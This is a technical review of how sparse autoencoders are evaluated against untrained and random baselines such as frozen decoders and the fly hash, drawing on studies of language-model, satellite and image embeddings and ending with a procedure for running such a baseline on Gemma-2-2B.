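The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to a trained SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues base their most ambitious argument on it. They suspect that SAEs undergo lazy training, in which a network's error falls sharply while its weights barely change from their random starting values. If so, the directions in a trained decoder would be mostly random, and the names people give them would have little basis.

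Their evidence comes from tracking a JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of training, it explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder columns still had a cosine similarity near 1 with their initial values. After 10%, it explained 0.82, and the similarities had fallen to around 0.8.

This is weaker support than it may seem. The unexplained variance fell from 0.20 at 5% of training to 0.14 at the end, a reduction of nearly a third. A cosine of 0.8 means that a column has turned by 37°, and it turned that far in the first tenth of training. The published measurements stop there, so they don't show the columns' final directions.

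Korznikov and colleagues add a mathematical argument. A column of the soft-frozen decoder can reach only directions within a cosine of τ = 0.8 of its start, a region known as a spherical cap. The probability that a given feature direction lies inside at least one of the m caps is at most

m · exp(−nτ²/2)

With 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 units, this probability is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder can't align with meaningful features except by chance, and that its good scores must come from clever combinations of nearly random directions.

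The bound is correct, but it concerns whether a column can point *exactly* along a feature. A column can move a long way towards a feature without reaching it. If w is the column's starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, the column is free to become

d = 0.8w + 0.6f

This vector has length 1, a cosine of exactly 0.8 with its start, as the rule requires, and a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. A feature and a random start are almost always nearly perpendicular, so training can turn any column to a cosine of about 0.6 with practically any direction. Without training, the best of all 73,728 columns would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the feature.

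Several columns together can match a feature more closely than one can alone. If two units fire for the same feature and both their columns have turned towards it as far as they can, the learned parts of the columns add up while the random parts partly cancel. The sum of the two columns has a cosine of 0.73 with the feature, and the sum of eight has 0.90. With 160 units active per input, an SAE has enough units to form such groups. Whether the soft-frozen SAEs form them is untested, but it would be consistent with their good reconstruction and editing and their weaker results when probed one unit at a time.

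The permitted movement seems to matter a great deal. At layer 12 with BatchTopK, a decoder frozen at uniform random directions explained 0.430 of the variance. Letting the columns turn by up to 37° raised this to 0.785, and removing the limit raised it only to 0.852. So 84% of the reconstruction gain from training the decoder is possible within the limit. The soft-frozen decoder is better described as a restricted learner than as a random baseline, and its good results don't show that learning is unnecessary.

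These results do count against a stricter reading of SAEs, in which each decoder column is the direction of a feature. A soft-frozen column has a cosine similarity of at most about 0.6 or 0.7 with a typical feature, yet the SAE scores as well as a normal one on AutoInterp and editing. Neither test can therefore confirm that a column points in the direction of the feature its label describes.

### From a criticism of SAEs to a criticism of their measures

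The first version of *Sanity Checks*, from February 2026, drew harsher conclusions than the current one from November. It described the artificial experiment as a failure of SAEs in general, with 9% of features recovered, and reported TopK's success only in an appendix. It attributed good probing scores to the large number of units, some of which would match a concept by chance. It also presented the editing results as evidence against claims that SAEs find causally meaningful features.

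Chance could explain only the results with a frozen encoder. The headline probing score of 0.69 came from the model with a frozen decoder, whose encoder had been trained on 500 million tokens, so the number of units can't be the whole reason for that score.

According to the abstract of the current version, three of four kinds of SAE failed on the artificial data. TopK's result is in the main text. The significance tests are also new. The conclusion is now that existing measures are "insufficient to certify" that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues use the same wording in the abstract they published with ICML, a machine learning conference.

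The milder conclusion fits the evidence much better. A decoder of random directions scores 0.69 on this test and a trained SAE scores 0.72, so the test can't show whether the trained decoder's directions are right.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs with frozen parts scored almost as well as a fully trained one on Gemma, and inferred that TopK's near-perfect recovery of artificial features was an artefact of the simple setting. That doesn't follow. If these measures can't show that an SAE has found real features, a frozen SAE's similar score can't show that the trained TopK SAE failed to find them. TopK's advantage on artificial features may or may not carry over to language models.

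### Frozen decoders on satellite data

The same control gives clearer results outside language. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied it to networks that condense a year of satellite images into one vector for every ten-metre square of land. They mainly used AlphaEarth, a Google model with 64 numbers per square, and Tessera, which has 128. Their SAEs had 1,024 units, with about 16 active at a time. The baseline was a BatchTopK SAE with a trained encoder and a decoder frozen at uniform random directions.

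Maps let researchers check units against what is on the ground, without a language model to write descriptions. Benson and colleagues also compared the SAEs with principal components on reconstruction. The table gives explained variance with about 16 active units or components.

| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.973 | 0.919 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.934 | 0.828 |
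| 16 largest principal components for each square | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.775 | 0.534 |
| First 16 principal components for every square | 0.696 | 0.519 |

Every trained SAE beat every baseline. On AlphaEarth, the frozen decoder left 22% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for the trained BatchTopK SAE.

Comparing the two rows for principal components shows the effect of competition without expansion. Choosing the 16 largest components separately for each square, instead of using the same 16 everywhere, closed 67% of the gap to BatchTopK on AlphaEarth and 50% on Tessera. This method has no expansion, yet it explained more than choosing from 1,024 random directions. It does learn its directions from the data, but by a much simpler method than training an SAE.

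Random directions did worse still on wider vectors, as expected, because the best match among them gets worse as dimensions are added. For OlmoEarth, a model whose vectors have 768 numbers, Benson and colleagues used 4,096 units with about 185 active. The trained SAE explained 0.870 of the variance, compared with 0.785 for as many principal components as active units and 0.598 for the frozen decoder.

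### Are the trained units easier to read?

To measure readability, Benson and colleagues sorted the classes of 14 published maps into 20 groups, such as water, cropland and forest. They counted a unit as aligned with a group if its activation alone could separate one of the group's classes from other land with an AUC of at least 0.65. A unit that marked a class by being inactive on it also counted. Ideally, each unit would align with exactly one group.

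A typical entry of the raw AlphaEarth vector aligned with 12 of the 20 groups, whereas 88% of the active units in the Matryoshka SAE aligned with at most one. The share was 89% for the SAE with a frozen decoder, so reaching this level did not require training the decoder. A trained BatchTopK SAE, the closest match to the frozen one in design, reached 94%.

Only 8% of the Matryoshka units matched exactly one group, while 80% matched none. Benson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. A unit that fires on a share p of a class's squares and nowhere else has an AUC of 0.5 + p/2, so it must fire on at least 30% of the class to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 units active at a time, the average unit fires on only 1.6% of all squares, so few units can match even one broad group and hardly any can match several. The count therefore favors units that rarely fire, whether or not they represent anything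 meaningful.

SAE units that did align with a single group also detected it less well than the raw entries did. When Benson and colleagues picked the most specific unit for each group, the average AUC was 0.75 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.84 for raw entries. The SAE units were better at ignoring other groups, but they missed more members of their own group.

The trained SAEs did slightly better on other measures. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 159 map classes at least one unit could detect. Their comparison included a fully untrained code that works much like the fly hash.

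| Code for AlphaEarth | Classes detected, AUC ≥ 0.60 | Classes detected, AUC ≥ 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw entries | 151 | 147 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| Frozen decoder | 129 | 110 |
| Untrained random code | 120 | 88 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |

For BatchTopK codes, training the encoder with the decoder frozen increased the number of classes detected, and training the decoder too added a few more. At the stricter threshold, the first step added 22 classes and the second added six. This fits the results on language models, where a trained encoder with random decoder directions did better at probing than a random encoder with trained ones. But the fully trained ReLU SAE detected slightly fewer classes than the untrained code, and each row comes from a single run.

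Two more scores measure whether the places that strongly activate a unit look alike in satellite images and whether they are close together. Every trained SAE averaged higher on both scores than any of three frozen decoders. The frozen decoders still achieved much of the trained SAEs' gain over a unit that fires equally everywhere. For visual similarity, they reached 83% to 87% of that gain on AlphaEarth and 64% to 66% on Tessera.

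Benson and colleagues looked for units that respond to woody vegetation in one climate, such as tropical forest or dry savanna. In the frozen decoder's best units, 98% to 99% of the 2,000 most active locations lay in the right climate zones, slightly more than for the best trained units. But maps showed that the frozen units covered much less of their zones than the trained units that Benson and colleagues had picked out. The frozen unit for dry savanna fired only in the Sahel and missed southern Africa, South America and Australia, while the one for tropical forest missed the Congo basin. The frozen units were also active on nearly all of a single 640-metre patch, whereas the trained units' activity varied within it. This suggests that the frozen units responded to a patch's location rather than its vegetation.

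Even the trained units may largely reflect geographic location. When Benson and colleagues divided all forest patches among several Matryoshka units, the groups matched vegetation and biome maps no better than random compact regions of the same size did. Neighbouring forests tend to share a climate, so almost any compact division of forests will appear to match these maps.

### Distances in an untrained code

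Benson and colleagues also tested a use that depends on how well a code preserves similarity. A model that predicts tree height in one region may fail in another, and its errors should be larger where the land is unlike its training data. The researchers measured the distance from each new location's code to those of its five nearest training locations, giving more weight to units that mattered for predicting the target, and checked how well this distance ranked the model's errors.

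The study compared distances between raw vectors with distances between sparse codes in 88 tests. The tests used 16 groups of held-out locations and varied how far the training locations had to be from them, either on the map or in climate. On AlphaEarth, the codes of a trained BatchTopK SAE raised the rank correlation between distance and error by a median of 0.17. A random projection followed by winner-take-all, with the same number of units and the same sparsity, raised it by 0.19. On Tessera, the trained codes raised it by 0.21 and the random ones by 0.07. Neither kind of code helped much when the target was elevation, which varies continuously within every type of land cover.

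## An untrained sparse autoencoder against human-labelled concepts

Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder but trained the decoder and threshold. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested an SAE with no training at all. They compared its units with concepts that people had labelled in photographs, so no language model had to describe the units. The SAE uses TopK, so its code is in effect a fly hash with dense weights.

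The photographs came from two collections, CUB and COCO. CUB has 11,788 pictures of birds from 200 species. Each picture has 312 yes-or-no labels, such as "black leg" or "spotted belly" (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, *SUB*, 2025). COCO has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. Two pretrained networks turned each photograph into an activation vector: CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone.

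Klotz and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on these vectors, with 128 to 4,096 units. All but JumpReLU had an L0 of 32, about the number of labels that apply to an average bird picture. The DINOv2 vectors have 384 entries, so the codes ranged from a threefold compression to an elevenfold expansion, well below the fly's 40-fold expansion.

### Matching units to labels

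A unit counts as firing on an image if its activation is above zero. Precision is the share of the images it fires on that have the label, and recall is the share of the labelled images that it fires on. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 does not count images where the label is absent and the unit does not fire. Accuracy does count them, and most labels are absent from most images, so a unit that never fired would have high accuracy. A unit that fired on every bird picture would have perfect recall, but its average F1 over the 312 labels would be at most 0.19.

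The one-unit test pairs each label with the unit that has the highest F1 for it, and the matching score is the average of these F1s over all labels. This penalises an SAE that divides a concept among several units, so Klotz and colleagues also search for a small group of units for each label, where the group fires whenever any of its members does.

1. Find the unit that best matches the labelled images not yet covered. The recommended version uses F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision.
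2. Add it to the group if this raises the group's F1 on the full label. Otherwise, stop.
3. Cross off the labelled images that the new unit fires on, and repeat until the group has three units.

The formula for the variant is

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose there are 12 images and the first six have the label "striped belly".

| Unit | Fires on images | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
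|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| B | 1 to 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| C | 5 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The one-unit test picks B, which scores 0.86. The group search starts with A, which has no false alarms but misses images 5 and 6. C fires on exactly those two, so A and C together match the label perfectly. If the search used F1 in the first step, it would start with B, which covers every labelled image, and adding more units could not remove B's two false alarms. Combining the two units with the best individual F1 scores, B and A, would also give only 0.86.

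When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 units per group in one TopK SAE, half of the bird labels used five or fewer. They set the limit at three because scores levelled off beyond that.

### Editing one attribute

A unit can match a label without responding to the attribute itself. If most birds with striped breasts stood in grass, a unit that responds to grass would match "striped breast" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in only one attribute and tested whether the matched units changed.

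They made the pairs with Flux2, an image-editing model. For birds, they gave it a picture to edit and a second picture showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast to replace a solid one. This produced 2,933 usable pairs covering 43 attributes. For COCO, they only removed objects, because a car inserted where a table had been would look unrealistic, and they kept 2,534 pairs. People checked every COCO pair. For birds, they checked only the pairs an image classifier had flagged, and a blind recheck suggests about 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty.

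The test compares each matched group before and after the edit. A group scores +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it doesn't change. The final score, TAPAScore, is the average for the added attributes minus the average for the removed ones. Suppose in 100 pairs, the groups for the added attributes switch on 40 times and off 5 times, while the groups for the removed attributes switch off 30 times and on 10 times. The averages are 0.35 and −0.20, so the score is 0.55. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for COCO, where nothing is added.

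A group that always fires scores zero on the edit test, and one that fires at random scores zero on average, however many units the SAE has. This gives the edit test a clearer floor than the matching test.

### Results without training

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs of all kinds and sizes with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. They also computed three scores from earlier work. The table shows the results for CLIP vectors relative to the trained SAEs.

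| Measure | Untrained SAE | Random activations |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, one unit or a group | clearly lower | clearly lower |
| Edit test | near zero | near zero |
| MonoSemanticity score (MS) | little change | little change |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | little change on CUB, lower on COCO | little change on CUB, lower on COCO |
| Neighbourhood preservation (CKNNA) | much higher | lower |

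Training can make an SAE match human labels much better, but it doesn't always. On COCO, with groups of up to ten units, a Matryoshka SAE had an F1 score 0.34 higher than an untrained SAE with 256 units, and 0.40 higher with 2,048. On DINOv2 vectors of COCO images, JumpReLU SAEs with 128 or 256 units matched the labels hardly better than untrained ones.

The edit test separates trained from untrained codes most sharply, probably because a hash is designed to change little when its input changes little. Changing a bird's breast from solid to spotted leaves its shape, its pose and the background the same, so the activation vector may move only slightly, and most of the same random units will stay active. The few that switch have no special connection to spots. A random unit may have matched "spotted breast" only because it responds to the general look of species that often have one.

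The untrained code may still encode the attribute when the score is near zero. The test uses at most three units per label, and a linear classifier that uses all the units might find it.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether trained units switched when they shouldn't have. Groups matched to attributes that the edit had not changed still switched in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on the bird images. They consider these rates low. Some false switches are to be expected on the bird images, where labels such as "yellow head" and "yellow crown" can share a unit, but 21% is still a substantial error rate for anyone who relies on a unit's label.

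### Why the monosemanticity scores barely moved

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced the monosemanticity score (MS) in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It measures the similarity among images that activate a unit. A separate image network turns each image into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly.

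MS usually agrees with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people the top images for two units and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. Over 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with MS 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two units' MS scores were within 0.1 of each other and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

A score can rank units correctly and still be high for a unit that fires on random images. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in a related network called BLIP2, and 0.07 in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. A unit that fired on random images would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP's vectors and 0.07 with DINOv3's. When Filus and Pokuciński scored the same SAEs with each network, CLIP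 always gave the highest MS and DINOv3 the lowest.

This may be why even random activations barely lowered MS in the test by Klotz and colleagues. The effect should be strongest on CUB, where every image shows a bird and any selection of images looks fairly uniform. Klotz and colleagues also averaged MS over all units, and they acknowledge that MS wasn't designed to grade a whole SAE.

This result changes how to read the original evidence for MS. Pach and colleagues compared SAE units with the neurons of CLIP itself. In each layer they tested, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE unit scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had no more units than the layer had neurons. They attributed the difference to the SAE's training objective. But the SAE's code was also sparse and the neurons' activations were not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning from that of sparsity.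 Including an untrained code with the same number of active units would have separated the two effects.

FMS uses the labels. It trains a classifier to detect concepts from the units and measures how the classifier's performance changes as units are removed or added. Random units can support a good classifier, which may be why FMS hardly fell on CUB, but this doesn't explain why it did fall on COCO.

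### An untrained code keeps more neighbours

CKNNA compares each image's nearest neighbours in two sets of vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure how similarly different networks represent the same data. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) used it to grade SAEs by comparing neighbours in the original vectors with neighbours in the SAE's code, and treated a higher score as better. The paper's trained TopK SAEs scored 0.762 with 64 active units and 0.874 with 256.

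By that standard, the untrained SAE of Klotz and colleagues was better than the trained ones. A hash should do well here because it gives nearby inputs many of the same active units. With random activations, the code has no connection to the image, so the score falls, as expected.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its inputs accurately, not to keep neighbouring inputs close together. A trained encoder can reconstruct accurately by responding very strongly to a few features. Two images that share one of these features may then be close together in the code even if they have little else in common. A random projection isn't tuned to particular features, so it is less likely to distort distances in this way.

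Training doesn't always make a code worse at preserving neighbours. Li's learned wiring and BioHash both beat random fly hashes at finding neighbours, but neither was trained to reconstruct its input. In Benson and colleagues' satellite experiments, trained SAE codes gave more useful distances than random ones for one of the two networks. CKNNA is a reasonable measure for searching a collection of images, but it is a misleading measure of whether units stand for concepts, because a code that has learned no concepts can score higher than one that has.

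### Why untrained matching scores rise with size

The untrained SAE's matching score rose steadily as the number of units grew from 128 to 4,096, on both collections and with both networks. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to chance, since a larger SAE is more likely to contain a unit that happens to match a label.

Chance alone can't explain the rise for common labels. With 32 units active at a time, the average unit fires on 25% of images in the smallest code and 0.8% in the largest. If it fired independently of the image, its expected F1 on a label that applies to 10% of images would fall from 0.14 to 0.01. Even a unit that fired on 0.8% of images, all of them labelled, could reach only 0.14, because it would miss most of the labelled images.

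Two other effects probably contribute. Untrained units still respond to the image, and the best of many random directions lies closer to a given concept than the best of a few. In 384 dimensions, the best cosine similarity rises from about 0.13 with 128 units to 0.18 with 4,096. Larger codes also have units that fire rarely enough to match rare labels. If a label applies to 1% of images, a unit that fires on 25% of all images can't score above 0.08, while one that fires on 0.8% could in principle reach 0.88.

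Trained SAEs benefit from the same effects. Without a correction, a larger SAE could look more interpretable than a smaller one merely because it has more units to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE:

adjusted score = trained score − untrained score

The untrained SAE has the same number of units and goes through the same matching procedure, so its score is also inflated by choosing each unit for its match to the label and then reporting that match. Comparing a trained SAE with this baseline corrects for the inflation. The correction is less exact for JumpReLU, which doesn't have a fixed number of active units, because the baseline is always a TopK code. The same comparison would show how much other results depend on training. *ConceptScope* (2025), for example, reports an average F1 of 0.72 for detecting visual attributes with trained SAE units.

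After the correction, adding units often stopped helping beyond a certain size. For CLIP vectors of birds, the adjusted matching score peaked at 256 units for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK, while JumpReLU was still improving at 4,096. The TopK SAE's edit score peaked at a much smaller size than its matching score and then fell sharply, so many of the matches it gained with size were probably coincidental. On COCO, matching improved up to roughly 512 to 1,024 units and then levelled off, and the edit scores of most designs eventually declined.

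Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes on this evidence, but the decline at larger sizes may be partly due to the small number of bird pictures. With 4,096 units, the whole collection has fewer than three pictures per unit. On test images, the reconstruction error of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rose with size on CUB but fell on COCO, which suggests that the larger SAEs overfitted the bird pictures. The decline was also milder with DINOv2, and the Matryoshka SAE did best on the bird edits at the largest sizes. These results are weak grounds for limiting the size of an SAE trained on hundreds of millions of words.

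### Concepts without labels

The tests cover only concepts that someone has labelled. In one trained SAE, the four top images for the unit matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. The unit may be a good one for tennis, but COCO has no label for tennis, so it counts as a poor unit for balls. A group of units was matched to "orange upperparts", but three of its four top images showed birds with orange underparts. The group seems to detect the colour but not its location. The group search can't correct this because a group fires when any of its members does. The search can combine units for different kinds of orange bird, but it can't require both "orange" and "upperparts".

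Wrong and rare labels also lower the scores. Klotz and colleagues found a picture of a bird with a clearly striped breast that annotators had not labelled as striped. For "purple underparts", which very few birds have, none of the top four images was correct.

The matching method also affects the comparison with the untrained SAE. Klotz and colleagues tried a standard method that takes into account how strongly units fire. With this method, trained SAEs still did clearly better than untrained ones on COCO. On CUB the difference was close to zero, and with one unit per label the trained SAEs did slightly worse. The researchers defend their own yes-or-no matching by arguing that a unit whose firing strength distinguishes several concepts isn't devoted to any one of them. The edit test supports them, since their groups responded to edits better than the other method's did on both collections.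 But on CUB, the trained units' advantage in matching depends on treating firing as all or nothing.

Even the best of the trained SAEs scored well below a supervised probe, a logistic regression that Klotz and colleagues fitted to the raw vectors for each label. The networks' vectors therefore contain much more information about the labelled attributes than any small group of SAE units does. Training made units more selective, but most of the information that separates the attributes was still spread over many units or missing from the SAE's code.

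These experiments covered only images, and an untrained SAE might do better or worse on text. The best random unit for a concept in Gemma-2-2B is only about half as well aligned with it as the best of 4,096 random units on DINOv2. This should make matching harder, but pooling a unit's activity over many words could offset the difficulty.

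## How to run the fly hash as a baseline for a sparse autoencoder

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the original fly hash with a trained SAE on a language model's activations. The closest is a control in Chanin's audit of SAEBench that used random weights without the fly's sparse wiring or competition between units.

### The closest existing test

Chanin took a published SAE with 16,384 units, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and made two damaged versions of it. One had random weights throughout and a single firing threshold for all units, set so that about 125 fired per token, as in the original. The other kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder's columns, so each unit fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

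| Test | Trained SAE | Random weights | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five units | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.857 |
| Sparse probing, newer version | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.881 |
| AutoInterp | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL editing | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.290 |

Chanin shortened some of the tests to save computation, so the scores can be compared with one another but not with scores from the full tests.

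On the first test, the random code improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as the trained SAE did. It scored 0.11 below the trained SAE, close to the 0.12 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder and a trained SAE on five-unit probing. Chanin warns that someone who saw only the probing score could mistake the random projection for a weak but meaningful SAE. The random code's AutoInterp score of 0.694 is no evidence that its units had describable meanings, because always answering "no" scores 0.71 on SAEBench's version of the test.

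The editing scores can't be used to judge the random code, because shuffling the decoder alone lowered a fully trained encoder's score to the same 0.29, far below the 0.5 for making no edit.

### Small choices that change the result

A fly hash differs from the random SAEs of earlier experiments in several ways at once.

| | Fly hash | Untrained TopK SAE | Frozen-encoder SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | zeros and ones, mostly zeros | dense and Gaussian | dense random directions |
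| Firing rule | k highest scores | k highest scores | random scores, trained threshold |
| Output of an active unit | its score, or 1 in the binary version | its score | its score |
| Centring | gives all inputs the same mean | none unless added | left to the trained threshold |
| Decoder | none | random | trained |

*On Design Choices in Similarity-Preserving Sparse Randomized Embeddings* (Kleyko and Rachkovskij, 2025) measured how much such details matter for similarity search. The experiments used the SIFT, GloVe and MNIST data of the 2017 study, with 20 units for every winner. Some choices made little difference. On SIFT and MNIST, results were similar whether each unit sampled 1.6%, 10% or 50% of the inputs. An automatic search that let some inputs reach more units than others found no noticeable improvement.

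Preprocessing had a large effect that depended on the type of output. Kleyko and Rachkovskij subtracted each entry's average over the dataset and then scaled every vector to length 1. This gave the best scores on all three datasets when the output was on/off, but the worst when the output was graded and compared by straight-line distance. When all inputs have the same length, ranking them by distance is the same as ranking them by angle. Graded codes still differ in length, so ranking them by distance gives a different order. Ranking both inputs and codes by angle removed the problem, so a neighbour test on language-model activations should use angles for both.

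How each unit picks its inputs mattered only for GloVe. The 2017 recipe makes every possible connection with the same probability, so some units get more inputs than others. Retrieval on GloVe improved substantially when every unit had exactly the same number. Kleyko and Rachkovskij link this to GloVe vectors having no zeros, and a rough calculation shows how it could happen. The 2017 preprocessing shifts each coordinate up by the size of its lowest value in the dataset, which leaves a typical GloVe entry about four standard deviations above zero. Each unit samples 30 of the 300 entries, give or take 5. Differences in the number of inputs therefore spread the scores by about 21 standard deviations of an entry, while differences in the sampled values spread them by only about 5, so the units with the most inputs win for almost every word.

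Switching between graded and on/off outputs can also change the results of a trained code. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested this in transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a network component's output from its input. Restricting the units to outputs of 0 and 1 changed sparse-probing accuracy by between −4.9 and +6.6 points, depending on the layer. Some of the gaps between frozen and trained encoders are no larger than these changes. A fair comparison scores both codes with graded output and then with on/off output.

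The hash loses less information from this simplification. If its scores follow a bell curve and the top 160 of 73,728 units fire, the scores of the firing units for one input differ from one another by only about 9%, so nearly all the information is in which units fire.

### Why some units could win every time

An activation vector x can be split into the average vector μ, which is the same for every input, and a remainder u that varies. A unit with weights w then has the score

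w·x = w·μ + w·u

The first term raises or lowers the unit's score by the same amount for every text. If μ is long compared with u, units with a large positive first term win the competition regardless of the text.

This problem gets worse as the common mean μ gets longer relative to u. With 160 winners among 73,728 units and scores that follow a bell curve, two unrelated inputs should share 0.2% of their winners if there is no common mean. They share 7% if μ is as long as u, 47% if it is three times as long, and about 82% if it is ten times as long, in which case most of the code would describe the average activation.

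The fly's normalisation doesn't prevent this. In the worked example with four channels, smells A and D activated entirely different units. Suppose a constant background adds 10 to channel 1 of both, making A (15, 1, 4, 0) and D (10, 5, 1, 4). The two totals are still equal, but both winners for each smell now sample channel 1, and the two smells share the unit 1+2. The same would happen in a language model if one entry of the activation vector were very large for every token. With 10% sampling, all the winners could come from the tenth of the units that sample that entry, and the other nine tenths would never fire.

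Subtracting μ from every vector removes the bonus. Setting the encoder's offsets to −Wμ has the same effect, because Wx − Wμ = W(x − μ). Quirke and colleagues initialize their transcoders this way. Scaling each centred vector to length 1 doesn't change which units win, because it multiplies all of an input's scores by the same number.

A few extreme vectors can distort the estimate of μ. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, remove the start-of-text token and any activation vector longer than ten times a reference length. A baseline should use the same filter as the SAE's training. Centring does not remove the high-variance directions that dominate random units.

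### The hash at the size of a real SAE

For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 inputs and the 73,728 units of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, the procedure is short.

1. Estimate the average activation vector on text outside the test set, and subtract it from every vector. A sample of 100,000 tokens, the number Korznikov and colleagues used to estimate how activations vary, should be plenty.
2. Let each unit pick exactly 230 of the 2,304 entries at random, and fix these choices.
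3. Add up each unit's entries, and keep the 160 highest sums.
4. Save the code in both forms, with the sums and with ones in their place.
5. Repeat with about ten independent sets of random choices, as Kleyko and Rachkovskij did, and report the spread.

Step 3 takes 73,728 × 230, or about 17 million, additions per token. A dense SAE encoder of the same size takes 73,728 × 2,304, or about 170 million, multiplications, each followed by an addition. The hash may still not run faster on a graphics processor, which handles dense multiplication very efficiently. It saves more compute by needing no training, so ten random hashes can take less compute than one SAE.

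Choosing the number of winners takes more care than choosing the number of inputs. Keeping 5% of units active, as in the fly, would give 3,686 active units per token, which is 23 times as many as the SAE has and more than the 2,304 entries in the activation vector. With graded output, the winners' scores would be 3,686 known sums of those 2,304 unknown entries, almost certainly enough to recover the vector exactly. A classifier could do very well on such a code even though the code would not be sparse in any useful sense.

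The best activity level also depends on the purpose. *Binary autoencoder with random binary weights* (2020) reports that a fly-like random code with on/off units preserved similarity best when 50% of its units were active. For testing individual units, the main comparison should use k = 160, with other runs from 80 to 320 to match the range of the SAE experiments. A separate run at 5% can show how the fly's own setting performs.

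The rule for choosing winners should also stay simple. Kleyko and Rachkovskij tried dividing the units into blocks and letting one unit win in each. This did worse than ordinary winner-take-all when both methods had the same number of active units, but better when both stored the same number of bits. A test of individual units should hold the number of active units equal.

A dense Gaussian version with the same centring, k and output is a useful second baseline. If it performs like the sparse one, the fly's wiring is just a way to draw random directions with less computation. The two could differ if concepts are concentrated in a few entries of the activation vector, because only 10% of the sparse units sample any given entry.

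Training a decoder by gradient descent, whether to measure explained variance or to make edits, turns the hash into a kind of frozen-encoder SAE, and the results should be labeled that way. An exact least-squares fit is possible but awkward because it involves a 73,728 × 73,728 matrix, which takes up about 22 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

### Which scores to trust

Sparse probing and AutoInterp work on a code without a decoder. Chanin's shuffled SAE scored the same on both as the intact one, within noise. The newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets, is the most reliable of these tests. It separated four clearly different SAEs better than any other measure except reconstruction.

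Two tests in SAEBench are best left out, because a win or loss for the fly hash on either would be hard to interpret. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men. It then switches off the units most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the units associated with one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. When the tests switched off 500 units, scores on both fell as SAEs trained. On artificial data, with ten units switched off, a perfect code built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal.

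Even the better tests can't resolve small differences from one training run. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, and a different SAE scored best for each seed on one-unit sparse probing with the default datasets. Differences between a random code and a trained one are usually larger, but the SAE should still be trained from at least three seeds.

The average AutoInterp score also depends on how units are weighted. Quirke and colleagues found that on/off units scored at least as well as graded ones when every unit counted equally, but often worse when frequently active units counted for more. The on/off coders contained a few units that fired very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these were mostly uninterpretable. A fly hash whose centring has failed would likewise have a few units that fire constantly and many that seldom fire. The results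 should include both averages and the distribution of firing rates.

The attribute-edit test that Klotz and colleagues ran on images would be worth adding, because random units scored near zero on it. Adapting it to text would require pairs of texts that differ in one labelled respect. A neighbour-preservation test would also help check the hash itself. The fly hash is meant to preserve similarity, so a very low score would suggest a faulty implementation.

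### Do the same units come back?

If training finds real features, two SAEs trained from different seeds should share many of them, while two fly hashes with independent random wiring would share units only by chance. Comparing seeds this way needs no labels or language-model judge, and the similarity expected by chance is easy to calculate. With 230 inputs per unit, a given unit's closest match among the 73,728 units of a second hash would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.18. For dense random directions, the figure is about 0.09.

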